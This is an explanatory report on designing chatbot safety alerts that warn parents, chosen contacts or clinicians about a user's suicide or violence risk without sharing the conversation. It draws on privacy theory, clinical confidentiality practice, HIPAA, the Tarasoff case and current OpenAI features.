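# Designing oversight that reveals risk without revealing conversation content

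## What does it mean to reveal a risk but not the conversation?

People use AI chatbots for homework, code and recipes, and also to talk about debts, illnesses and thoughts of suicide. Some of those conversations show that a person is in danger or is dangerous to someone else. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) usually keeps a copy, which it can search for signs of trouble. It can then warn someone outside the company, such as a parent, a contact the user has chosen, a clinician, the police or a regulator. Oversight that reveals risk without revealing content aims to tell the recipient about the danger without showing them the conversation.

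In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, even though respondents on average doubted that their conversations would stay private.

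Who learns that there is a risk is a separate question from who can read the conversation. In an invented case, a 15-year-old named Joel tells a chatbot shortly before midnight that he wants to die. In the same conversation, he writes that he has broken up with a boy his parents know nothing about, that he is failing chemistry, and that his friend Sam drinks before school.

### Four things a parent could receive

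From the transcript, Joel's mother would learn that he is thinking of dying and what set it off. She would also learn about the boyfriend and about Sam, who never used the chatbot. It is often hard to share one piece of information without revealing others, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Their example is a driver's licence, which shows bar staff everything on the card when they need only an age. The transcript can also be copied, and nothing technical would stop Joel's mother from sending it to his school or his grandparents.

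A topic summary lists the subjects a person has discussed but not what they said. *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a similar summary that Meta already offers parents, which shows up to ten topics from the last seven days and is also visible to the teenager. Joel's list might be relationships, chemistry, football and mental health. "Mental health" could refer to a psychology essay or to a boy wanting to die. The summary would therefore hint at the relationship Joel is hiding without telling his mother whether he is suicidal, which is what she most needs to know.

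An alert that gives only the type of concern might read, "There is a serious concern about self-harm on Joel's account." His mother cannot tell from this whether he wrote about self-harm once or every night for a month. She also cannot check whether the concern is justified, since he might have been quoting a song. Trask and colleagues note this conflict between privacy and verification. Someone could cut the date of birth out of a driver's licence and hide the rest, but no bar would accept the scrap as proof of age.

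The last possibility is that Joel's mother receives nothing. Joel keeps all his privacy, and she knows only what she knew before, which may be very little. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares what parents and teenagers write on Reddit about AI companions, which are chatbots people use for company. Parents noticed and acted on what they could see from outside, such as long hours and late nights. They can't see emotional support in the same way, so they learn of it only if their child chooses to describe it.

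Parents lean towards alerts. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents simulated exchanges between children and chatbots and asked what they would want to know. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries; some wanted more than one. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. The exchanges were mostly mild (in one, a child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars), so the results are a better guide to what parents want from everyday supervision than to what they would want on a night like Joel's.

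In the interview study *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts in youth development agreed that an alert should include context and advice on how to start a conversation with the child, rather than a raw transcript. That is sensible, but context can reveal what the child said. An alert reading "Serious concern about self-harm" is enough to send Joel's mother to his room. Adding "after a break-up" would help her more once she got there, but it would also give away his secret.

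### From the conversation to the parent

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, divide the path from a private conversation to the police into stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and later use by prosecutors and courts. They set aside alerts to parents as a separate route that leads mainly to care. The route to Joel's mother still starts the same way.

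The provider first stores what Joel wrote, and then a detector scores it. A detector is software, usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, and its score measures how strongly a message, a conversation or a whole account resembles a given kind of danger. If the score passes a threshold set by the provider, the software attaches a flag, which is an internal mark that the conversation may be dangerous and is visible only to the provider. In the next step, human review, a staff member reads the conversation and decides whether it meets a second threshold, which is a standard of evidence rather than a number. If it does, the provider sends an alert, which is a message to a recipient about one identified person.

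| Stage | Who can read the words | Who knows of a possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores the conversation | Joel and the provider | Joel |
| A detector flags it | Joel and the provider | Joel and, through the flag, the provider |
| Staff review it | Joel and the provider, whose reviewer has now read them | Joel and the provider |
| The provider alerts his mother | Joel and the provider | Joel, the provider and his mother |

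OpenAI's help page for parents, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, promises that a notification will not include the conversation. It also explains that specially trained reviewers evaluate serious self-harm concerns before a notification goes out. The two statements are compatible because the promise only limits what parents see. A stranger at the company has still read private details about the child before the parent learns anything.

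Trask and colleagues describe this difference as one between input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy means that whoever processes information cannot see it, as when a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot use it to infer the rest of what went in. An alert without a transcript gives Joel a fair amount of output privacy from his mother but no input privacy from the provider. Reviewers ease the bundling problem because they read everything so that his mother doesn't have to. But this means another party knows everything, and someone has to oversee that party, which Trask and colleagues list as a separate difficulty.

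Detection and review can both go wrong. A false alarm is a flag or alert raised when there is no danger, for example if Joel had been writing lyrics. A missed case is a real danger that produces no flag or alert. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky interactions between young people and chatbots. A provider that lowers its threshold will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. How many of its alerts are false also depends on the base rate, the share of people or conversations in which the risk is present. Most teenagers on most nights are not telling a chatbot that they want to die, so a detector has to find conversations like Joel's among a very large number of harmless ones.

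Where to set the threshold depends partly on whether one fears mistaken alerts or missed risks more. When OpenAI launched its alerts, it conceded in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some would be mistaken, but judged that better than staying silent. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* wanted to reserve alerts for crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Many of the parents also wanted to hear about drugs, bullying and sexual roleplay. Joel's message would trigger an alert under either standard, so the disagreement is about the far larger number of less serious conversations.

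### One person or many

Besides alerts and topic summaries, a monitoring system can produce an aggregate report, which gives counts or patterns drawn from many people's conversations, without names. A regulator might learn from one how many conversations by under-18s a provider flagged for suicide risk in three months and how many of those flags led to an alert, with Joel's case adding one to each total.

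Nobody who reads the aggregate report can help Joel, because nobody can tell that he is in it, but the report can show whether alerts go out at all in cases like his. His mother can help him if she gets an alert, but she can't learn from it whether alerts go out in other cases. A topic summary is also about one person, but it arrives whether or not anything is wrong. The word "summary" causes some confusion because people use it both for a list of Joel's topics and for a digest of a million strangers' conversations, and the privacy at stake is very different.

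An aggregate report can reveal who was flagged even if it leaves out names. If it gave figures for each school and Joel's school had a single flag, his classmates might guess it was his. Differential privacy reduces this risk by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a provider publishes. It can't protect Joel in the same way when the provider sends an alert about him, because the alert has to depend heavily on what he wrote.

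### Why an alert must give something away

No system can warn a parent without disclosing something, though providers and designers sometimes speak as if a good enough one could. An alert is meant to change what the recipient believes. If it doesn't make Joel's mother think he is more likely to be in danger, it has failed, however private it is.

Trask and colleagues use the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard clear a bag without seeing what is inside. The guard still needs to learn something about the bag. A dog that barked at every bag, or at random, would protect travellers' privacy perfectly but be useless. So the realistic aim for an alert is to reveal one fact and as little else as possible. Even that is difficult, because the mother can combine the alert with what she already knows. If she has noticed that a certain boy no longer comes round, a bare alert may be enough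 for her to work out the rest.

Once a parent has switched alerts on, not receiving one looks like good news, but it is good news only to the extent that the system catches real cases. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the institute updated in October 2026, received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. A parent in that position is arguably worse off than one who never had alerts, because having them on gives the parent a reason to stop worrying.

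### Whether the disclosure is proper

If every useful alert discloses something, secrecy is the wrong standard for judging privacy. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum proposed another standard, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its setting. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks such a norm, but a tax office that asks for a statement of earnings does not.

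Nissenbaum argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that a full description of an information flow must specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it moves. This condition, the "transmission principle", might be consent, confidence or a court's warrant. Joel sent his words to a chatbot, about himself and Sam, in order to get a reply. The alert goes from the provider to his mother, on condition that a reviewer finds a serious concern. It also contains something Joel never wrote, a judgement that he is at risk. Nissenbaum treats such inferences as higher-order data and asks whether the norms for the raw data are enough to govern them. They are not enough in Joel's case, because a promise to keep his messages from his parents doesn't settle whether the provider may tell them what it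 concluded from those messages.

On this theory, an information flow that breaks settled norms is suspect but not necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum would weigh it by the interests of the people it affects, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. The purposes matter most here. She points out that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. If part of the point of Joel's late-night conversation is that a troubled teenager can say what he could not say elsewhere, routine transcripts would defeat that purpose. One of the experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* thought that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. An alert sent only when Joel's life may be at stake does that purpose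 much less harm, and it serves his interest in staying alive, which outweighs most others.

The weak point is the choice of setting. Few norms exist yet for confiding in a chatbot, so the analyst has to borrow them from something older. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that this leaves too much open, and predicts that in court well-funded companies would keep winning the argument over which comparison applies. Joel's chatbot looks like a counsellor, a diary or a search engine, depending on who is arguing. Cheon and colleagues deal with the problem by owning up to it. They start from the rule that a provider uses conversations only to produce replies and must justify any other use, and they call this a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. They then borrow safeguards from confidential counselling and private messages. The objection seems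 to me​​​​​​​

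## When do clinicians break confidentiality, and how much do they say?

Among settings that resemble a chatbot conversation, medicine and counselling have some of the most detailed rules for breaking a confidence. If Joel had told his paediatrician that he wanted to die, she would have had to tell his mother. She would probably not have mentioned the boyfriend, and she would have gone over the wording with Joel first.

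### The promise and its limit

Clinicians who treat adolescents usually offer conditional confidentiality, meaning they promise privacy but explain in advance when they will break it. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk*, updated in January 2026, advises doctors to see teenagers alone for part of each visit and to explain that whatever the patient says then will stay confidential unless someone's immediate safety is at risk. The Academy's one-page version recommends having this talk when patients turn 12, and not right before screening them for suicide risk. A teenager who first hears of the limit a minute before being asked about suicide has an obvious reason to answer no.

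*Considerations for privacy and confidentiality in adolescent health care service delivery*, a Canadian Paediatric Society position statement (Agostino and Toulany, 2023), recommends explaining the limits of confidentiality to both teenagers and their parents, ideally before the first consultation. It also discourages doctors from asking a teenager in front of a parent whether they would like some time alone, since it is awkward to say yes. Some parents worry that confidentiality encourages risky behaviour or undermines their role as protectors, and an early conversation lets them raise these concerns before there is anything to hide.

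Doctors may also break confidentiality over risks other than suicide. The General Medical Council's *Making decisions*, part of the British medical regulator's guidance on patients under 18, gives the examples of abuse or neglect, serious crime, and behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as serious addiction, self-harm or joy-riding. The doctor would keep Joel's failing chemistry grade and his relationship private under any of these rules. She might worry about his friend Sam's drinking, but she would not normally break Joel's confidence over a second-hand remark about a friend.

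Under the American wording, clinicians promise patients confidentiality unless someone's "immediate safety" is at risk, but the Academy also tells them to notify parents if a screening questionnaire or a private talk detects suicide risk. According to the Academy, most positive screens do not need emergency care, so a teenager with passing suicidal thoughts could reasonably expect privacy and then find that the doctor is about to call in a parent. A chatbot company that copied the promise word for word would have the same problem, and would do better to tell users what triggers an alert.

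### What the parent hears

Before speaking to a parent, the clinician tells the teenager that the parent will be told. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests letting the teenager choose whether they or the clinician will break the news, and whether the other will be in the room. The teenager can't stop the disclosure but keeps some control over how it happens.

The Academy also supplies a script in which the clinician reads the patient a draft of what the parent will hear, asks whether it sounds right and invites additions. In the example, the parents of a boy called Jaime learn that he is having thoughts of suicide that scare him, that these get worse at night, and that he has trouble sleeping. They don't learn why he feels this way. A similar message about Joel would be far more useful to his mother than "serious concern about self-harm", and it wouldn't mention the break-up.

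The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* (December 2025) sets out the interview that follows a positive screen in patients aged 8 to 24. The clinician sees the patient alone where possible and asks how often the suicidal thoughts come, whether there is a plan, how serious the patient is on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether they have attempted suicide before. The clinician also asks about sleep, drugs, bullying, trouble at home and reasons for living. The parent then joins them. The script has the clinician mention the positive answers from the screening questionnaire and ask whether the child had shared any of this before, without going through the rest of the interview.

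After that, most of the information comes from the parent. The clinician asks about the child's history, any changes in mood or appetite, how the family stores dangerous items, and whether the parent feels able to keep the child safe at home. The parent can also speak to the clinician in private. The disclosure therefore begins a joint assessment, and the clinician can correct a poor first impression within minutes, whereas Joel's mother would have nobody to ask about an alert on her phone.

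British guidance puts more weight on judgement in the individual case. The General Medical Council expects doctors to tell a young person what they propose to disclose and why, unless doing so would defeat the purpose of the disclosure or increase the risk of harm. Doctors should normally ask for consent, but not if they have already decided to disclose whatever the patient says. If disclosure is necessary to protect someone from death or serious harm, they should promptly inform "an appropriate person or authority", who need not be a parent.

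Sometimes a parent is the wrong person to tell. Agostino and Toulany warn that disclosure to a parent can expose an adolescent to abuse or get them thrown out of the house, and they advise clinicians to ask first why a patient is reluctant to talk at home. The General Medical Council's *Protecting children and young people* directs doctors to take concerns about abuse or neglect to an appropriate agency. When a patient fears getting into trouble, the American Academy recommends that the clinician talk with the parent separately to gauge the parent's reaction and ability to keep the child safe.

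### What the law permits

The main American rule is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds "covered entities", chiefly health insurers, hospitals and most clinicians. It does not normally bind a company that offers a general chatbot directly to the public, but it can serve as a model for one.

The relevant paragraph of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets two conditions for disclosing information to avert a threat. The clinician must believe in good faith that someone's health or safety, or the public's, faces "a serious and imminent threat", and that telling someone is needed to avert or reduce it. The recipient must also be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat. This second condition is easy to overlook, but it is very useful for designing alerts. Joel's mother, asleep down the hall, meets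 it. His school does not meet it at midnight, and a regulator who reads quarterly figures does not meet it at any time.

The paragraph permits disclosure without requiring it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leaves the meaning of "serious and imminent" to clinicians, and promises in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* not to second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. In HHS's example, a teenage patient makes a credible threat to seriously hurt fellow students. The therapist may alert the police, a parent, school administrators or anyone else who may be able to reduce the danger, and the disclosure may include psychotherapy notes.

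The rules treat a confession of past violence differently from a threat. Clinicians may report an admitted violent crime to help the police identify or catch someone, but not if they learned of it through counselling or therapy, or through a request for such help. A permitted report can contain only the patient's statement and certain identifying details, so the rule closely resembles a written specification for an alert.

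Most other disclosures fall under the minimum necessary rule, which says a permitted disclosure should contain no more than its purpose requires. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), which advises HHS, quotes the regulation as requiring "reasonable efforts" to keep to that limit, and observes that people care how much of their information is shared as well as whether it is shared. A therapist who warns a school about a planned attack can therefore name the student and describe the threat, but has no reason to mention the family's history of depression.

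The rule has large exceptions. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists disclosures to a clinician for treatment, those the patient has authorised, and those other laws require. HHS also explains that a clinician may generally share a child's health information with a parent acting as the child's representative, even without a serious and imminent threat, subject to state and other law. *Confidentiality and Disclosure* describes a similar position in psychiatry, where therapists in most jurisdictions may discuss a child's treatment with the parent at their own discretion. Joel's privacy from his mother would therefore depend much more on state law and his doctor's professional habits than on HIPAA.

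The General Medical Council's *0–18 years*, the British standard, applies the same duty of confidentiality to children as to adults. It tells doctors to anonymise information where they can and to "keep disclosures to the minimum necessary".

Age matters most when the only person in danger is the patient. Under the General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, a doctor should usually respect the refusal of an adult with the capacity to decide, even if this leaves the patient at risk of death. If Joel were 25 and refused to let anyone tell his mother, a British doctor could press him to change his mind but would normally have to accept his answer, provided he had capacity. HIPAA's threat paragraph makes no such distinction. An adult who names a trusted contact for chatbot alerts in advance has consented to them, which removes much of the difficulty. A company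 that called an adult's relatives without such consent would often be going further than British doctors are allowed to.

When a patient poses a danger to others, the doctor must weigh the harm that silence could cause against the harm that disclosure could do to the patient and to public trust in the profession. The doctor must consider whether a less intrusive step would be enough. British doctors must also record their reasons for disclosing.

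### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

HIPAA allows clinicians to break confidentiality in some circumstances, but in some American states they can also be liable for failing to do so. This liability goes back to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

In August 1969, according to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, decided with two colleagues that Poddar should go to a psychiatric hospital for observation, and wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the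 police to return the letter, ordered that the copies and Moore's therapy notes be destroyed, and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October he killed her.

Her parents sued, and the court ruled that their allegations, if true, could support a claim. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court framed this as a duty to protect, with a warning as one way to meet it, although people often call it a "duty to warn".

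The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists could not predict violence reliably and were wrong more often than right. The court agreed that prediction was difficult, but said therapists need only use ordinary professional skill in making it, and noted that Moore had predicted the killing. It also considered the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because such predictions were so unreliable.

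The court was considering therapists who warn about a few patients they have interviewed, and its reasoning about the harm of unnecessary warnings depends on that. An unnecessary warning does little harm if a therapist gives one or two in a career, but a detector that scores millions of conversations could produce false alarms in numbers the judges had no reason to consider.

The Tarasoff court also considered how much a therapist should reveal. It observed that patients often express threats in therapy but carry out few of them, and said therapists should not disclose threats routinely. When disclosure is necessary, the court said, therapists should make it "discreetly" and protect the patient's privacy as far as preventing the danger allows. This is in substance the minimum necessary rule that HIPAA adopted decades later. Tatiana Tarasoff would have needed to know that Poddar meant to kill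 her, and perhaps when, but not what was in his therapy notes.

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The court made an exception for the therapists because Poddar was their patient, which gave them a special relationship with him. The police had heard about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but the court found that they had no such relationship with him or Tarasoff, and so had no duty to warn her. Because knowing about a danger was not enough to create the duty, lawsuits against chatbot companies have to argue about the company's relationship with its users as well as what it knew.

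States differ on when therapists must act on a patient's threat. California's legislature narrowed liability in 1985 to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* in 1999, and Texas law allows but does not require therapists to alert police or medical staff. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* in 2016, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never specifically threatened. A national chatbot company that wanted to follow the clinical rule on threats would therefore have to choose which state's rule to use.

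### Does confidentiality make people talk?

Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the new duty would lead to more violence, because patients who needed treatment would avoid it or hold back during it. Chatbot alerts raise the same worry, because Joel may stop confiding in anyone if he knows that his mother may be alerted. Most of the evidence on this question comes from clinics and predates chatbots.

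In a 1997 randomised experiment, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 pupils at three suburban Californian high schools listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with stated limits, or did not mention it. Among pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The effect on willingness to seek future care was larger, with 67% willing after a promise and 53% without one.

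Stating the limits made pupils less willing to return to the doctor. Of those who heard the unconditional promise, 72% said they would return, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional promise and 53% of those who heard none. The conditional promise therefore kept roughly half the benefit. That is encouraging for a chatbot company that wants to be honest about its alerts, but the pupils were only predicting what they would do with an imaginary doctor and had nothing at stake.

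For *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002), Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinic had to tell parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, 47% said they would stop using all its sexual health services, and another 12% said they would delay or give up some of them. These too were predictions, and they came from girls who had chosen a confidential clinic. Parents would also have been notified whether or not a girl was in danger, so the survey is better evidence against routine transcripts or topic summaries than against an alert reserved for emergencies.

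A larger American survey by Rachel Jones and colleagues, published in 2005, helps explain who would leave. If parental notification became compulsory, 79% of girls whose parents already knew they used the clinic would still go there for contraception, compared with only about 30% of those whose parents did not know. An average across all users can therefore hide a heavy loss among the young people with the most to conceal, such as Joel on the night he wrote to the chatbot.

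The best-known study of Clark's prediction about violence is Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty*, from 2014. States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, which let Edwards compare changes in their homicide rates. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. This may be because patients avoid therapy or conceal their thoughts, or because therapists turn away patients who seem dangerous.

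The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, roughly the American level in the 1980s, a 5% increase would mean 1,000 more killings, all by people who would have avoided violence if their therapists had been free to stay silent. Edwards's data are state totals and do not follow individual patients into or out of treatment. States also did not adopt these laws at random, and homicide rose and fell unevenly between them in those decades for other reasons, such as the crack trade. The study is a good reason not to assume that compulsory warnings save lives on balance, but it is weak evidence that they cause a thousand deaths a year.

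### When the clinician receives the alert

Clinicians also share information with other clinicians, and may tell them more than they tell a parent. In the script in NIMH's *asQ Suicide Risk Screening Toolkit* (2020), when a young patient screens positive, the nurse tells the patient that she will share the answers with a named clinician. When speaking to a parent waiting for results, she mentions only "some concerns about your child's safety" and a further evaluation. Similarly, HIPAA's minimum necessary rule does not apply when a clinician needs the information for treatment.

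Of all the people a chatbot company might alert about Joel, his therapist may have the least need for the whole conversation. She can see Joel, ask the questions in NIMH's assessment and find out for herself how often he thinks of dying and whether he has a plan. His mother has no such training, so a bare alert leaves her with more to guess. An alert can therefore contain less when the recipient is able to find out more by asking.

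Sending the therapist less also helps keep the conversation from reaching parents through the patient's medical record. Agostino and Toulany point out that few electronic record systems specifically protect patients' confidentiality as they enter adolescence, and that the online portals attached to these systems can show parents diagnoses and test results. If the therapist filed Joel's transcript in his record, his mother might read about the boyfriend there, even though the company had taken care not to send her the transcript.

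Regular summaries of a patient's chatbot use are not triggered by danger, so the patient's agreement has to justify sharing them, as a threshold does for alerts. The American Academy's habit of reading the wording aloud would transfer well to summaries. A patient could see each one, correct it and delete parts before the therapist received it. The summary would then be less complete, and a patient determined to hide a relapse could do so, but that patient can already hide it in therapy sessions.

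Alerts to therapists have drawbacks too. Joel's next appointment might be nine days away, and few therapists check messages at midnight. In a state that follows *Tarasoff*, an alert about a threat to someone else could also make the therapist responsible for a danger that strangers had inferred from text. A therapist might reasonably refuse such alerts unless someone else covered her off-hours.

### How far the comparison holds

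A chatbot company differs from a clinician in ways that affect both when it should disclose a risk and what it can sensibly say. The most obvious difference is that the company's reviewer cannot ask Joel anything. In a clinic, a positive screen leads to an interview, in which the clinician asks whether the patient is having thoughts of suicide right now. The reviewer has only what Joel has typed and cannot hear his tone of voice. But the chatbot is still talking to Joel and could ask him, so companies could narrow part of this gap by changing how they design the product.

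A company is limited less by not knowing Joel than by not knowing his family. Emergency staff assess teenagers they have never met, and the company may hold months of Joel's conversations, while his paediatrician sees him for twenty minutes a year. But the company cannot see how his mother reacts to the news or judge whether she will be frightened, kind or furious about the boyfriend. If the messages suggest that the danger is at home, it may be wrong to alert a parent, and a company that has set up alerts only for parents has no one else to notify.

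Clinicians' duties are the hardest part of their practice to carry over to companies. AACAP's *Code of Ethics* (2014), written for American child psychiatrists, gives the practitioner obligations to both the young patient and the guardians. A psychiatrist who breaks them can face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. HHS can defer to clinicians' judgement because others hold them to account for it. The legal presumption of good faith also depends on how the clinician learned of the threat. The clinician must have either actual knowledge (HHS's example is the clinician's own dealings with the patient) or a credible report from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. A classifier's score fits neither description well. Until companies have comparable duties, there is little reason to defer to their decisions in the same way.

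Companies could still adopt some of clinicians' record-keeping practices. The General Medical Council requires doctors treating young people to record their reasons whether or not they decide to disclose information. If a company recorded why its reviewers dismissed flags, outsiders would have something to inspect when a case went wrong.

Telling the young person first is the practice that most needs changing before a chatbot can use it. It is humane and fairly safe in a clinic, because the clinician is in the room and NIMH's guide requires that a patient with current suicidal thoughts not be left alone. But Joel is alone in his bedroom, and a message that his mother is about to find out could comfort him or push him to act before she reaches the door. The company could have the conversation much earlier, as paediatricians do when patients are 12. When Joel first linked his account, it could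 have shown him an example alert, explained what would trigger one and let him say which adult he would want to come.

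## What are parents and chosen contacts told today?

OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google don't show parents their children's conversations, but they differ a good deal in what they send instead. OpenAI and Meta alert parents about self-harm. Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots based on fictional characters, tells parents only how long their child has spent there. Google appears to be building alerts for its chatbot, Gemini. Adults who use ChatGPT can choose in advance who should be told that they may be suicidal, but teenagers can link their account to only one parent or guardian, who receives every alert.

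### OpenAI's alerts to parents

Joel's mother would receive alerts only if she and Joel had linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. Alerts are then on by default, but OpenAI warns on its help page that they may take a few hours to start working. If Joel had accepted the invitation at ten in the evening and written his message shortly before midnight, his mother might not have received an alert.

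When OpenAI launched the alerts in September 2025, they covered only self-harm. In July 2026 it began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. An update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, lists what should not count: fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions. In August OpenAI added alerts for disordered eating and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to limit what they share. By late November it was also gradually introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or an account is temporarily suspended over serious concerns about violence.

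An alert about a ban reveals less than one about self-harm. A banned teenager already knows the account no longer works, and the parent learns of the ban much as they would learn of a school suspension. A self-harm alert passes on a judgement that Joel may not know anyone has made. Trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out, but OpenAI says only that violence alerts "may follow a different review process".

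The newer triggers don't cover everything a teenager can do in ChatGPT. Disordered eating triggers an alert only in ordinary chats, not in Work or Codex, the modes for carrying out tasks and writing software. The violence alert is triggered when ChatGPT ends a conversation over violence, which it does only in ordinary chats, so a teenager using voice mode can't set it off.

The alert contains a brief description of the type of concern, any action OpenAI has taken on the account, and links to support where available. *For 2nd time in a month, OpenAI rolls out parental controls* (2025), a WIRED article reposted on the Awesome Capital blog, described an example email from before the launch. Its subject line mentioned safety concerns but not suicide, a sensible precaution when phones display new messages on a locked screen. The alert would state broadly that the child may have written about suicide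 or self-harm, which is much less than a paediatrician would normally tell a parent. It might also include experts' advice on how to talk about it.

At the launch, a parent could ask OpenAI for the times of the conversation. The current help page does not list this option. Vidhya Ramalingam is the head of Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation that OpenAI consulted. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Ramalingam calls notifying parents "with a route to more context" a critical first step. The help page directs parents to OpenAI's support staff, who can take questions about an alert but cannot provide the transcript, so in practice a parent who wants more context has to get it from the teenager.

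### Could a parent ever see part of the chat?

In an early news report, *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, Jackson (2025) wrote that OpenAI might share part of a teenager's conversation with parents if reviewers found acute distress. Another early report, ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Parental Controls to Help Protect Kids*, also described an exception to the rule that parents can't see chats.

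The confusion probably came from OpenAI's website. NTD's *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls to ChatGPT Following Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes it as saying that "parents don’t have access to their teen’s conversations, except in rare cases" of possible serious risk. The rest of the sentence explained that in those cases OpenAI might notify parents, sharing only the information needed for the teenager's safety. Anyone who missed that explanation would reasonably conclude that parents could sometimes read the chat. The WIRED article had already reported on launch day that alerts would contain no direct quotations.

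OpenAI has since made its wording firmer. In an older version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised to share "only the information needed to help support the teen's safety", which could in principle include a sentence from the chat. The version from late November 2026 rules out sharing the conversation, transcript or chat history.

A firm rule is easier for a teenager to understand and trust, but it can keep parents from learning something they need to know. Suppose Joel had written that he would do it on Saturday, when his parents were away. Under the minimum necessary rule, a clinician could tell his mother about Saturday because she would need to know it to keep him safe. A "brief description of the type of safety concern" seems to exclude the day, even in paraphrase. OpenAI could keep its ban on quotations and still let reviewers share facts from a short, fixed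 list, such as whether the teenager has mentioned a plan or a time.

OpenAI does not currently promise parents that alerts will arrive within a particular time. At launch, it expected them to arrive within hours of a flag and was trying to shorten the delay. Its help page now says the alerts are not real-time monitoring. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August, listed the delay and the number of families with linked accounts among the things outsiders did not know. The institute's testers later received no alerts from newly linked accounts.

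The help page also doesn't specify whether OpenAI tells the teenager when it sends an alert. Joel can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking his account, but OpenAI then notifies his mother. She might find that message more worrying than some alerts, especially if it arrived at midnight.

### A contact the user chooses

In September 2025, the WIRED article called it highly unlikely that OpenAI would extend these protections to adults, because of the company's privacy concerns. OpenAI extended them in May 2026, but only to adults who ask for them. A user over 18 (19 in South Korea) can now name one other adult for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

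The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and they have a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can name someone else. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. The feature works only on personal accounts, not on accounts that an employer or university provides through OpenAI's shared workspaces, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

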